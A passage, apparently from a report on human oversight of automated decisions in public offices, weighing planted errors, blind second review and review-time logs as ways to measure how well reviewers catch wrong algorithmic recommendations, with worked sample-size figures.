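The office does not know *d* in advance, so it assumes 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of 10 percentage points, it needs about 96 planted errors. If it plants one error in every 100 cases, the eight reviewers will together see four a day and finish in 24 working days. If they catch 58 of the 96, the detection rate is about 60%, and the true figure probably lies between 50% and 70%.

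That is good enough to judge the office but not an individual reviewer, who will have seen only 12 planted errors. A reviewer who catches six could have a true detection rate from about 21% to 79%.

Planted errors also cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. A wrong date of birth is easy to plant and to spot, but nobody in Allegheny County could have planted the false zeros before knowing about them. The office has to withdraw each planted error before it affects an applicant. Planted errors also do not measure how often reviewers override right recommendations. If an algorithm is right 95% of the time, review reduces errors only when the detection rate *d* is more than 19 times the false override rate. At a detection rate of 60%, reviewers who override more than about 3% of right recommendations add more errors than they remove.

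A blind second review can measure both rates. A second reviewer uses the case files to decide a random sample of cases, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The EDPS describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle". In one, which is similar to blind review, two people assess a case separately. In the other, the second person checks the first person's decision, so they could defer to that decision as well as to the AI.

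Blind review costs far more, because the office has to wait for real errors to turn up.

| Margin of error for *d* | Wrong recommendations needed | Routine cases, if 1 in 100 is planted | Blind reviews, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 9,600 | 1,920 |
| 5 points | 384 | 38,400 | 7,680 |

The office would handle the routine cases anyway, but the blind reviews are extra work. At 20 minutes each, 1,920 of them take 640 hours, or 16 weeks of one person's time. They also give the office data on 1,824 correct recommendations, enough to estimate a false override rate of 3% to within about 0.8 percentage points.

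The second reviewer makes mistakes too. With an error rate of 5%, he or she will correctly contradict about 91 of the 96 wrong recommendations in the blind review, but also wrongly contradict about 91 of the right ones. Somebody then has to settle about 180 disagreements, half of them false alarms. If the office reviews the sample only after the decisions take effect, some applicants will already have suffered from the errors it finds.

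Even when a decision has no agreed right answer, as with many legal decisions, a blind review can show how strongly the AI's recommendation influences reviewers. If blind reviewers reach the AI's result in 70% of cases and reviewers who see the recommendation reach it in 92%, seeing it probably accounts for the 22-point difference. People can disagree about whether those decisions are better or worse, but the office can no longer claim that its staff decide independently.

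Logs of review time and overrides are the least laborious method because they cover every case without extra reviews. They are good for detecting implausibly fast approvals, such as a long file approved in two seconds, but poor for distinguishing a careful reviewer from one who opens the file and leaves it unread. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that this could reflect justified trust as well as uncritical reliance.

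The office could learn more from its logs by combining them with the planted errors. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors when they spend at least three minutes on a case and 20% when they spend less, the office has some reason to allow more time. It should then test longer reviews on a random half of the cases, because the slower reviewers may just be more careful.

Logging can also change the behaviour it measures. Staff who know that managers track review times may leave files open without reading them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cited electronic surveillance as one reason Polish clerks were reluctant to correct the algorithm, so reviewers may make fewer overrides if their office questions them individually about the ones they make.
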